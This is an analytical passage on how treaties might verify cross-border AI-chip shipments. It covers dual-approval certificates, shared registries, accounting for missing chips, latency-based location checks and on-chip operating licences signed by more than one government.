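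Yearly declarations would be too slow for chips. Chemical declarations are due about three months after the year ends, so the OPCW might not see a mismatch in a January shipment for 15 months. In that time, a company could train several AI models on chips it was not supposed to have. Advance notice of each shipment, as in Iraq, suits chips better. Old gaps in the records are less of a problem for chips than for nuclear material. Plutonium that went missing decades ago could still end up in a bomb, but chips have a short working life, so an unexplained gap matters less each year as newer chips replace the missing ones.

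A threshold would also have to be set carefully. If inspectors ignored differences below 1,000 chips a year for each pair of countries, a buyer could collect 900 unreported chips from each of ten exporting countries. A unit based on processing power, similar to the effective kilogram, would partly help because a few powerful chips would count as much as many weak ones. But even small amounts can matter, since Iran's undeclared uranium was far below the IAEA's threshold and still supported its centrifuge tests.

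Unreported shipments were the main weakness in all four systems, and they would be for chips too. If inspectors found an undeclared H200, its serial number would lead them to Nvidia's records and the first buyer, much as packaging led inspectors in Iraq to the supplier of growth media. The rule in Iraq that unreported items were presumed illegal would work well with serial numbers, because an honest owner could easily show when a chip had entered the records. But inspectors would first have to find the chip, which requires access beyond declared data centres.

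Because people can use chips remotely, inspectors learn less about a chip's use by visiting a data centre than they learn about a centrifuge's use by visiting a laboratory. Neither government's transfer report would name the remote users unless the agreement required it.

Inspectors might also lose access, as they did in Iraq. Frazier reported that after Iran's government removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, the agency "lost continuity of knowledge" about the country's centrifuges. Chip inspectors who returned after such a gap could scan every serial number again and identify the missing chips, but they would not know where those chips had gone or what their owners had done with them.

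The Iraqi system is the best technical model for chips because it combined advance reports from both sides, a single number for each transaction, and inspections anywhere. It is also the least likely to be repeated. Iraq accepted it after losing a war and while under sanctions, and still shut the inspectors out for almost four years. The United States and China would have to accept similar inspections voluntarily, at sites where their most valuable companies keep commercial and military secrets.

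## How would an AI agreement with two approvals work, step by step?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI agreement in which both the exporting and the importing state must approve every chip shipment. Researchers have proposed many of the parts, including chip registries, international licences and paired trade restrictions. Most of the others, such as import certificates and delivery confirmations, come from the older treaties.

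### Who gets a vote in the published proposals?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the members of an agreement share a list of countries to which they restrict exports of AI chips, so that an exporter would in effect need a licence from an international authority. They think it would be hard to keep this working if a member later decided to break the agreement. They also describe a registry in which data centre operators record which chips they own and where the chips are, with a new entry at every sale. They estimate that governments could set up the registry in less than a year. Neither scheme requires the buyer's government to approve a shipment.

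A registry could also start at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers report their output, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Governments could use this registry to refuse licences to exporters whose reports looked suspicious, but the registry itself would not control exports. A separate database would track each chip's owner, location and declared use by serial number. National agencies would still issue the export licences, with a quota for each buyer, and would not need the importing government's approval.

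Two other proposals also start with the seller. Under *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, their recipient and any transfers the recipient already plans to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, which would begin with a registry of transfers reported by producers, sellers and resellers. The agreement would restrict non-member countries' access to the most advanced chips.

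Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, pair import restrictions on AI products with export restrictions on chips. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate AI to an agreed standard. Participating states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. A government could improve its access to chips by earning a certificate, but it would not have the vote on each shipment that a two-approval agreement would give it.

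The closest proposal to an agreement with two approvals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even within one country. An international technical body would have to approve the transfer, and the sending and receiving states would both work with it on the route, custody and receipt. The body would normally approve transfers between members and refuse all others.

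The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Both governments would therefore have to accept a shipment from the United States to China. China could also veto a shipment of the same chips to India, but India would have no vote under the treaty.

| Proposal | Who would approve a chip export | Would the recipient state have a vote? |
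|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | An international authority, in effect | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | The exporting state | No |
| Trager and colleagues | The exporting state, if it considers the recipient country certified | No |
| Scher and colleagues | An international technical body, subject to council vetoes | Only if it sits on the council |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a chip location registry in seven. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, has the custody database. Only three of the eight included export controls on AI chips. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not questions of sovereignty, which would include the importing state's consent.

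Researchers may also have ignored the importing state's consent because governments can already turn chips away at their own borders, as China did with the H200. A vote under a treaty would add little to that power, but it would produce evidence, because the importing government would have to give a dated answer about a particular order and show it to the other parties.

### A request for 20,000 chips

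The following procedure is this reference's own construction from the published proposals and the older treaties. No government has proposed it.

1. The buyer asks its own government for permission.
2. The importing state checks the order against its limit.
3. The importing state issues an import certificate for the chips and the site.
4. The exporting state issues a licence that matches the certificate.
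5. The seller dispatches the chips and reports their serial numbers.
6. The importing state confirms what arrived.
7. Both states enter the delivery in a shared registry.
8. Both states must consent before the chips go to another owner or country.

Suppose Brazil and the United States belong to an agreement that limits the computing power on each member's territory, and a Brazilian cloud company wants to buy 20,000 H200s. The figures for Brazil are invented. The company's request lists the chip model, the quantity, the seller, the data centre and the customers who will use the chips remotely. An international inspectorate assigns the order a number, as the UN's joint office did for Iraq, so that even a refused request leaves a record.

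The agreement needs a unit that works for different chips. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same processing speed, so the order comes to 20,000 H100-equivalents. Brazil's limit is 200,000. It already has 170,000 and has issued certificates for another 15,000 that have not arrived. The room left is:

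room = limit − computing power held − computing power certified but not yet delivered

Brazil's limit is 200,000 chips. It holds 170,000 and has approved another 15,000 that haven't been delivered, which leaves room for 15,000. It refuses the order for 20,000 because accepting it would take the total to 205,000. Without the deduction for undelivered chips, Brazil would appear to have room for 30,000 and could approve two orders for the same space. Chips made in Brazil would count as held once they left the factory, which avoids the gap in the narcotics convention's check on exports.

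Very small orders could skip the procedure. The draft treaty requires monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. But if the exemption applied to each order separately, the cloud company could avoid the procedure by splitting its 20,000 chips into 1,250 orders of 16. The limit would need to apply to the total that a buyer and its subsidiaries acquire in a year.

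### Should Brazil have to explain its refusal?

If a government must give reasons for a refusal, the other parties can compare those reasons with what it does later. If Brazil refuses the cloud company because there is too little room under the limit, then certifies 20,000 chips for a state-owned company a week later, the other parties can ask how that room became available. Reasons would also help them tell whether a refusal enforces the limit or protects local chipmakers.

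The argument against requiring governments to give reasons is that they would withhold the sensitive ones. An intelligence agency that suspects a buyer of working for a foreign military won't want to say so in a shared file. Officials would probably write something bland instead, and the other parties would learn nothing.

A short list of codes would be enough. Brazil could mark the refusal as "over the limit", "buyer not cleared", "site not suitable" or "national policy". It would have to explain only the first, which anyone with access to the registry could check by arithmetic. The other parties would learn little about a single order from the "national policy" code, but they could see how often a government used it.

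The registry should also record refusals by the exporting state. Members of existing export control groups tell each other about refusals so that a buyer turned down by one member cannot simply go to another, and Trager and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI. In this example, though, the United States never considers the order, because Brazil has already refused it. The inspectorate could get both answers every time by sending each request to both governments at once, but that would create extra work on orders that cannot go ahead, and American officials would have little reason to examine them carefully. It makes more sense to ask for both answers only when the importing state refuses for reasons other than its limit.

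The Brazilian company can cut its order to 15,000 chips, wait, or find someone willing to give up older ones. Suppose Brazilian data centres scrap 19,000 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020 with just under a third of the H100's speed. This frees about 6,000 H100-equivalents and raises Brazil's remaining allowance to 21,000. Under the draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. This agreement would need the same rule, because otherwise Brazil could declare the A100s scrapped and keep using them.

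### Two documents for one order

The company applies again and Brazil issues a certificate for 20,000 H200s. It names the buyer, the seller and the data centre, and expires after six months. Brazil sends it directly to BIS rather than through the companies, to guard against forgery. The certificate doesn't list serial numbers, since Nvidia may not have made the chips yet. If the chips were already in stock, Brazil could list their serial numbers, but Nvidia would then need an amended certificate whenever it replaced a faulty chip before shipping.

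BIS then checks the buyer and issues a licence with the same order number, model, quantity and site. It may license fewer chips than Brazil certified but never more. Asking for the importing state's decision first would help avoid another stockpile like the one reported in Hong Kong.

American licensing rules already require exporters of some goods passing through the United States to attach any available evidence of the original exporting country's "approval or acquiescence", according to CustomsMobile, which reprints the rules. Acquiescence is too weak for this procedure because it may mean only that a government did not object.

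A certificate could cover one shipment or a full year of shipments. A yearly certificate would save both governments work and let companies plan. Brazil could allow the cloud company 60,000 chips for the year and let it decide when to import them. But a shortfall in one delivery would be hard to notice if later deliveries could make up for it, and Brazil could not respond to new information about the buyer without revoking the whole certificate.

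Paperwork is not a strong reason to choose yearly certificates. Even if ten million AI chips crossed borders every year in consignments of 1,000, governments would issue only 10,000 certificates, less than a third of the number of notices they already exchange about drug precursors each year. A sensible compromise is to vet the buyer and the site once a year and certify each shipment of chips. The US draft rule withdrawn in March 2026 had a similar first stage, since buyers of larger quantities would have needed preclearance before they could seek export licences, according to RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026).

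If either government doesn't answer an application, that should count as a refusal. Otherwise, an application that nobody read would be treated as approved. Some legitimate orders would probably get stuck, since importing governments have a record of leaving notices of precursor chemical shipments unopened. But a buyer whose order is stuck will complain until somebody deals with it. If silence counted as approval, the buyer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else might notice that the application went unread.

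Giving an international body a vote as well would mainly help guard against collusion. If Brazil and the United States both wanted to exceed the agreed limits, only an outsider would have a reason to object. But another vote would slow trade, as the long waits in Iran's procurement channel suggest. Countries would also be reluctant to join if a dispute between the United States and China could block an order for their universities, which could happen under the draft treaty's council vetoes.

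The inspectorate could instead have a narrow power to stop an order when the documents are defective. It would check that the certificate and licence match, that the order fits within the limit and that the site is on the list of declared data centres. It would not decide whether Brazil should have the chips. For this check alone, silence could count as consent after 14 days, since both governments would already have agreed and a backlog at the inspectorate should not block the order. The two governments could still lie together, but they would have to do so in documents that inspectors could later compare with what they find at the data centre.

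### Four hundred chips short

Nvidia notifies the inspectorate 14 days before shipping the order, the notice period in the draft treaty, and inspectors may watch the packing. The 20,000 chips travel in 2,500 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia sends the list of serial numbers to BIS and the inspectorate. Brazilian customs officers do not see the list until they have made their own count, so the two reports are independent.

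Customs officers can scan 2,500 server labels fairly quickly, but a label does not prove that eight working H200s are inside, so they would have to open a random sample of servers. Scher and Thiergart also warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined adversary, who could move a label or alter a number. More secure identification depends on features built into the chips.

Someone other than customs could do the count. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank IAPS, considers three candidates for checking American exports: BIS, the exporting company, and independent auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. The exporting company is a poor choice here because its count would only repeat the seller's data. Independent auditors could help a country with few trained officials, if neither the buyer nor the seller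 chose them.

The Brazilian officers find 2,450 servers, which hold 19,600 chips, so 400 are missing. The missing chips are 2% of the order and 25 times the amount that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to carry out a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which their treaty would ban training. If training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, the missing 400 could do it in about a month.

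Brazil confirms the 19,600 chips within a week and reports the other 400 as missing. Comparing the two lists shows which 50 servers the missing chips were in. The servers may still be in an airport warehouse, or Nvidia may never have packed them. A thief could have taken them, or Brazil could have received them and lied. The shipping weight, the seals and the airline's records should rule out some of these explanations.

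While the inspectorate investigates, the agreement has to assign the missing chips to somebody. If Brazil could report them lost and order replacements, a dishonest government could gain 400 chips above its limit by hiding a delivery. But if the chips counted toward Brazil's limit, an exporter could use up that limit by reporting shipments it never sent.

The parties could avoid both problems by making the United States responsible for the 400 chips until Brazil confirms receiving them, while keeping Brazil's certificate open for the same number. The United States would then have a reason to trace the chips, and Brazil could not use the space for replacements. The table shows how Brazil's account changes, in H100-equivalents.

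| Event | Held in Brazil | Certified, not delivered | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil refuses the first request | 170,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Data centres scrap 19,000 A100s | 164,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 |
| Brazil certifies 20,000 H200s | 164,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| 19,600 H200s arrive | 183,600 | 15,400 | 1,000 |
| Outcome A: the missing 400 arrive | 184,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Outcome B: Nvidia proves it never sent them, and Brazil cancels the rest of the certificate | 183,600 | 15,000 | 1,400 |

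If nobody has found the chips when the certificate expires, the inspectorate would have to decide whether to give Brazil back the room reserved for them. Doing so is reasonable after one unexplained shortage, particularly if the airline's records suggest a theft before arrival. After several shortages at the same airport, the inspectorate could keep the room blocked until Brazil allowed a search. The United States would keep the missing chips on its account, so an American seller could not remove chips from the records by reporting them lost.

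The parties would also have to decide whether a shortage should block other orders. Suspending all trade with the buyer would make both companies search harder for the missing chips, but it would be harsh if a pallet were only delayed. Blocking only the replacements until someone explains the loss would protect the limit with less disruption.

### Who may read the registry?

Both governments now enter the 19,600 chips in the registry, which links each serial number to an owner and a site. The draft treaty's register would also describe the connections between chips, because a well-connected cluster is more useful for training. Members would update it at least every 90 days, which is often enough to confirm old stock but too slow for new deliveries. In 90 days, 400 H200s could complete three of the banned training runs. In this procedure, the parties would therefore record each delivery within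 a week and use the 90-day report to confirm that the chips were still at their registered sites.

Full records let an inspector choose a serial number at random and ask to see the chip. A rival could also use them to learn where Brazil keeps its computing power and which company is expanding. Military planners would object most strongly, because an enemy could use the list of sites to choose targets.

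Sharing only national totals would protect these secrets but make errors hard to find. If Brazil reported 183,600 chips and the inspectorate calculated 184,000 from export records, nobody could tell which chips made up the difference. Chemical weapons inspectors have this problem with yearly totals.

A compromise is to give the full records to the inspectorate and only totals to the other parties. The parties would then have to trust the inspectorate to keep the records secret and calculate the totals honestly. The two governments could reduce this dependence by each publishing a hash of every serial number. A hash function always turns the same number into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse, so anyone could see that 19,600 entries matched and 400 did not. Because serial numbers follow patterns, an outsider could guess them and test each guess, so the two governments would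 have to add a secret code to every number before hashing it.

The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspections for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. The registry could have a similar exception that lets Brazil disclose the number of chips at a military site but not the address. Those chips should still count toward the total, unlike special military stocks under the narcotics convention, which are in effect left out.

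### Moving the chips again

A year later, the Brazilian company wants to sell 2,000 of its H200s to a company in Argentina. The sale counts as a new import for Argentina, so Argentina must have room for the chips and issue its own certificate. Brazil, now the exporting state, issues the licence. Brazil's total falls only when Argentina confirms the delivery, so one country is always responsible for each chip.

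Whether the United States should also have to agree is more contentious. If its consent weren't required, a buyer that BIS would have refused could get the chips through Brazil. But a permanent veto would give the United States influence over hardware that a Brazilian company had paid for, a kind of dependence importing countries already complain about. The parties could let the veto lapse after a set number of years. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so an older one would be less dangerous if misused. After the veto lapsed, the chip would still count against the limit of whichever country held it.

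If the original licence listed the transfers that the buyer already planned, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, both governments could approve them along with the first delivery. This would work for a cloud company that expects to move its chips to a larger building, but not for one that might sell them to a buyer it has not yet identified.

The draft treaty requires the same notice and approval for moves inside Brazil as for exports. That seems excessive for a limit on national totals, which such moves do not change. Notifying the inspectorate would be enough if the new site were already a declared data centre. A change of owner should need consent even if the chips stay where they are, because a company that BIS had refused to supply could otherwise get the 19,600 chips by buying the Brazilian firm that owns them.

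Repairs need a simpler rule. When a data centre returns a faulty chip to Nvidia, Brazil would record an export and then an import for the replacement, and requiring a full set of documents for each would be excessive. The parties could let Nvidia swap chips one for one under the original certificate, as long as the replacement was the same model and the faulty chip reached Nvidia before the replacement left. In an emergency, such as a flood at the data centre, the owner could move the chips first and report the move as soon as possible. Inspectors would check that every chip had reached the new site.

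## Could both governments keep control after delivery?

Approving a shipment at the border gives governments no control over the chips afterwards. To keep some control, they could send inspectors to count the chips, have the chips report roughly where they are, or require chips that stop working unless permission is renewed. Inspectors already do some of this counting, and Nvidia has begun to offer location reports, but nobody sells an AI chip that needs two governments' permission to run.

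### Counting the servers again

IAPS compared only methods that the US government could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. The table gives IAPS's ratings of the methods for checking location.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Forge papers or hide behind shell companies |
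| Site visits | Established | High | Show inspectors fake servers |
| Live video | Relatively established | Medium | Feed in AI-generated pictures |
| Recalling chips at random | Novel | High | Send a replica or swap serial numbers |
| Timing the chip's replies | Novel | High | Tamper with the connection or the server that measures it |

Before a site visit, the owner sends a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks, and the inspectors check a random sample. The sample can be fairly small. Suppose the Brazilian company in the earlier example secretly sold 50 of its 2,450 servers. Inspectors who looked for 150 servers chosen at random would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They need a reliable list to do this, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. Without a list, inspectors could still notice that a building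 was too small for the chips it supposedly held.

Inspectors need to confirm that a server is genuine as well as in the right place. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group put non-working replicas where the real servers should have been, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have missed the substitution. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. IAPS recommends checking visitors' and guides' credentials in advance and testing that the equipment runs. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with a secret key built into the hardware, a process called attestation.

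Site visits take a lot of staff time, so IAPS would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections take less. An inspector can direct an employee with a camera to a particular rack and ask for something unscripted, such as holding up a code, which a prepared film would not show. It is less clear how long this will work against software that generates video in real time.

Recalling chips avoids the journey. BIS would name some serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to courier those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that had left the country would probably not get back in time. IAPS argues that this would be a small burden, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate the Brazilian company would replace about 88 of its 19,600 chips a year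 anyway, so recalling 150 would nearly triple the number it removed. The burden would be trivial only for a much larger owner, or if inspectors accepted a smaller chance of catching a theft.

BIS has too few staff to do much of this work itself, so IAPS favours accredited private auditors. The importing state would see those auditors as American agents. If both governments had to accredit them, each could block an auditor it distrusted and both would receive the same report. Recalled chips could go to an office of the agreement's inspectorate instead of an embassy, with officials from both states present when the box was opened.

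### How far away is the chip?

A chip can also prove that it is near a known place. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × (reply time − processing time) ÷ 2

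Suppose a landmark in São Paulo receives a reply after 7 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. The signal then spent at most 6 milliseconds travelling there and back. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of a signal in optical fibre, the chip is within 600 kilometres, in Brazil or off its coast. A microwave link would carry the signal at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 900 kilometres and include parts of Paraguay and Argentina. A careful inspector would use the larger figure. Both figures rule out China, because a reply from there would take at least 90 milliseconds.

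Most errors make a chip look further away than it is, because cables take detours, networks get busy and the chip may be slow to sign. An honest owner could therefore fail the test. The remedy is to repeat the test, keep the fastest reply and put landmarks closer to the large data centres.

The owner could slow the replies to hide where a chip is. That cannot make a distant chip look close, so inspectors could treat persistently slow replies as a failed check and send somebody to look. An unusually fast private line is more of a problem, because it could make a distant chip look close if the inspector has assumed ordinary internet speeds. IAPS also warns that an adversary who took over a landmark could fake the measurements. If somebody extracted a chip's secret key, a different device at the approved site could answer in its place.

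The method cannot show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. Shenzhen is about 30 kilometres from central Hong Kong, which adds only 0.3 milliseconds to a reply, less than the ordinary variation in many networks. Timing also gives inspectors no information about chips in transit or in storage, such as the H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, because a chip has to be installed and connected before it can reply.

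It is cheap, however. IAPS cites estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even the highest annual figure is about half a percent of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

### Nvidia's software and Congress's bill

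In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor their chips across several data centres. It can indicate which country a chip is in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that it is free and open source, and that it uses cryptography to check that a chip is genuine.

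On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence outside the United States. The tool's records help customers show BIS auditors where their chips are. At the time, it covered just over 100,000 data centre chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's frontier AI chips. The requirement does not apply to companies that buy chips for their own use.

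A smuggler has no reason to install the technology. Missing chips would be noticed only if somebody had a list of every chip that should be reporting, which a registry would provide. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

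Congress may soon require some kind of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would order the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December.

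The Act's text is less definite about the method than its name suggests. An August 2025 version would have required "location verification" before export (House Rules Committee, 2025). By June 2026, the text would have required a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (House Rules Committee, 2026). The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose this requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as acceptable mechanisms. A chipmaker might therefore comply without using response times to locate its chips.

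Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him the opposite in technical discussions, though never in writing. The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence make Foster's account plausible, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

Under both Nvidia's requirement and the bill, the American government receives information, but the importing government gets none unless its companies pass it on. Sharing control would take little new technology, since each government could run its own landmarks and the chips could respond to both sets. The importing state would then have its own evidence if the exporter accused one of its companies of moving chips.

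### A chip that needs permission to run

Location checks can reveal a violation, but they don't stop the chip from working. Under an operating licence, a chip would run at full power only while its licence was valid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to build this. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, small security circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. When the allowance is nearly used up, the chip generates a new random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for more computation together with that number and sends it back. The circuits check the signature against a public key stored permanently in the chip. Because the number changes every time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

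Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%. So many copies would be hard to disable one by one.

Both governments could keep control if the chip stored two public keys, one American and one Brazilian, and accepted only licences with both signatures. The chip could also store more keys and accept any licence signed by at least a set number of the keyholders. ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's address system, already protects its most important key this way, requiring at least three of seven keyholders from around the world to take part before anyone can use it.

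If a licence needs signatures from k of n parties, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chip. The table applies this to a chip that the United States has sold to Brazil.

| Who must sign | Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 1 | 1 | Washington can stop the chip alone |
| The United States and Brazil | 2 | 1 | Either government can stop it alone |
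| Any two of the United States, Brazil and an inspectorate | 2 | 2 | No party can stop it alone, but the two governments can ignore the inspectorate |
| Any three of five parties | 3 | 3 | Three parties can run the chip or stop it |

The second and third columns always add up to one more than the number of parties, so making it harder to run a chip without agreement makes it easier to shut one down. Adding signatories cannot remove that conflict.

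The two-signature rule gives Brazil little extra control over chips on its own territory, where it can already cut off a data centre by sending the police or disconnecting the power. Its signature matters mainly if thieves take the chips abroad, because Brazil could then make them useless by refusing to sign the renewal. The rule does not protect Brazil if the United States refuses to sign. Brazil would need the two-out-of-three rule for that, but the choice of inspectorate would then become very contentious, because the inspectorate would decide every dispute between the two governments.

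### What happens when one side won't sign?

A refusal would take effect only when the current licence ran out. If licences lasted a month, the Brazilian company could keep using its 19,600 H200s for up to a month after the United States stopped signing new ones. On the figures behind the draft treaty discussed earlier, a cluster of that size could complete a banned training run in about 14 hours, or about 50 in a month. A licence meant to stop such runs would have to last days at most. But a shorter licence would make it easier for a broken connection or a slow official to shut down a data centre whose operator had done nothing wrong.

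The chip could slow to a fraction of its speed instead of stopping completely. This would let a hospital's software keep running but make a large training run impractical. The parties could also require a week's warning and a hearing by the inspectorate before anyone withheld a signature. Both measures would make an unjustified refusal less harmful, but they would also give a cheat more time.

Losing control of a signing key would be worse than missing a renewal. If a thief copied the American key and that key was stored permanently in millions of chips, nobody could replace it in them. Requiring several signatures helps because one stolen key would not be enough to issue a licence.

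Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100 has a built-in identity key and counters that record how much computation it does. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with some features that stayed off until the buyer paid for a licence. But Intel's buyers were paying customers, not governments trying to break the lock, and ordinary chip software can access the H100's counters. Ansari rates computation metering on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. The article cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work began in 2027, the system would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and 2035.

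Chips already in data centres would remain outside joint control because owners cannot add security circuits to finished chips. Weaker software controls might work on some of them. A state that wanted to cheat would probably use older chips or domestically made ones.

### Two keys for sixty missiles

Britain and the United States shared control over the use of sixty American Thor missiles that the Royal Air Force operated in eastern England between 1959 and 1963. The United States owned the nuclear warheads, and a 1958 agreement made any launch a joint decision. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear attack without the other.

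The arrangement is a counterexample to the claim that no sovereign state would accept a foreign veto over hardware on its territory. But Britain was a close ally. It also had its own bombers and nuclear bombs, which needed no American key, so the United States could make a Thor useless without leaving Britain defenceless. A country that bought licensed chips would probably want the same reassurance, in the form of other chips that nobody could switch off, and an agreement would have trouble monitoring those chips.

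A disagreement between the two governments would also be more disruptive for a data centre than for a Thor missile site. Thor missiles normally sat unlaunched, so Britain lost nothing from day to day by leaving its key unused. A data centre is supposed to run all the time, so its owner would lose money whenever a signature was missing. Officers from both countries were present at the missile sites and could see what each other did, whereas a chip's owner would see only that a licence had not arrived.

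From 1962, the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it kept with NATO forces in Europe, and it controlled the codes. An operating licence with only an American signature would be more like those locks than like the Thor missiles.

### The H20 and the fear of a hidden switch

China has already objected to the possibility of such controls. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking on exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents.

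Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer argued that building them in would give hackers a way to attack everyone's computers. The regulator published no evidence of a hidden control. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports that August.

Nvidia also argued in 2025 that optional software under the user's control was different from a backdoor in the hardware. Its rule for neoclouds has weakened that argument, because a company that must run Fleet Intelligence to get chips has little choice about using it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. This would be unlikely to reassure a Chinese official who suspected the chips.

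Supporters of operating licences can reply that outsiders could inspect the controls. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the part of the chip that enforces the rules. Chinese engineers could read the whole design and check that it accepted only properly signed licences. Together with a two-out-of-three rule, this inspection would address the fear that Washington might use the declared switch on its own.

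It would not deal with an undeclared switch. One of Petrie's security circuits would have about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors, and an undeclared switch could be almost anywhere in the rest, or in the software Nvidia supplies with the chip. Nvidia would be very unlikely to publish the design of the whole processor, because competitors could copy it.

Joint inspection would help somewhat. Inspectors from both countries could take chips at random from a shipment, cut them open and compare the circuits with the agreed design under an electron microscope. The inspectors would need only a few samples, because a switch intended for a general embargo would have to be in nearly every chip. Without the full plans, however, they would find it hard to recognise the switch among 80 billion transistors. A flaw that lets an outsider in can also look like an honest mistake, so the two sides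 would be left arguing about intent.

The reply therefore addresses the fear of a known switch but not of a secret one. However, an importer already risks a secret switch when it buys an ordinary foreign chip, even without a licence system. China's limited H200 imports suggest that its government will accept that risk on a small scale. No design, however open, would satisfy the government if it raised the issue mainly to help Chinese chipmakers.

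Location checks with landmarks in both countries are a more realistic starting point, because they give neither government the power to turn anything off. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Beijing will have to decide whether to admit American chips with the kind of tracking its regulator complained about in 2025.

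## What would matching records reveal, and what would they miss?

If one government lies about a chip shipment, the other government's record can expose the lie. If both lie, or if neither knows about the chips, comparing their records reveals nothing. The comparison could therefore miss a lot of computing power. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). China also makes its own chips, and its companies rent others in foreign data centres.

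### Who has to lie?

Suppose 1,000 chips leave the United States for Brazil, and each government reports its side of the shipment to an inspectorate.

| What happens | American record | Brazilian record | What the inspectorate finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States hides the shipment | Nothing | 1,000 chips | A gap |
| Brazil hides the delivery | 1,000 chips | Nothing | A gap |
| Both governments hide it | Nothing | Nothing | No gap |
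| A smuggler avoids both governments | Nothing | Nothing | No gap |
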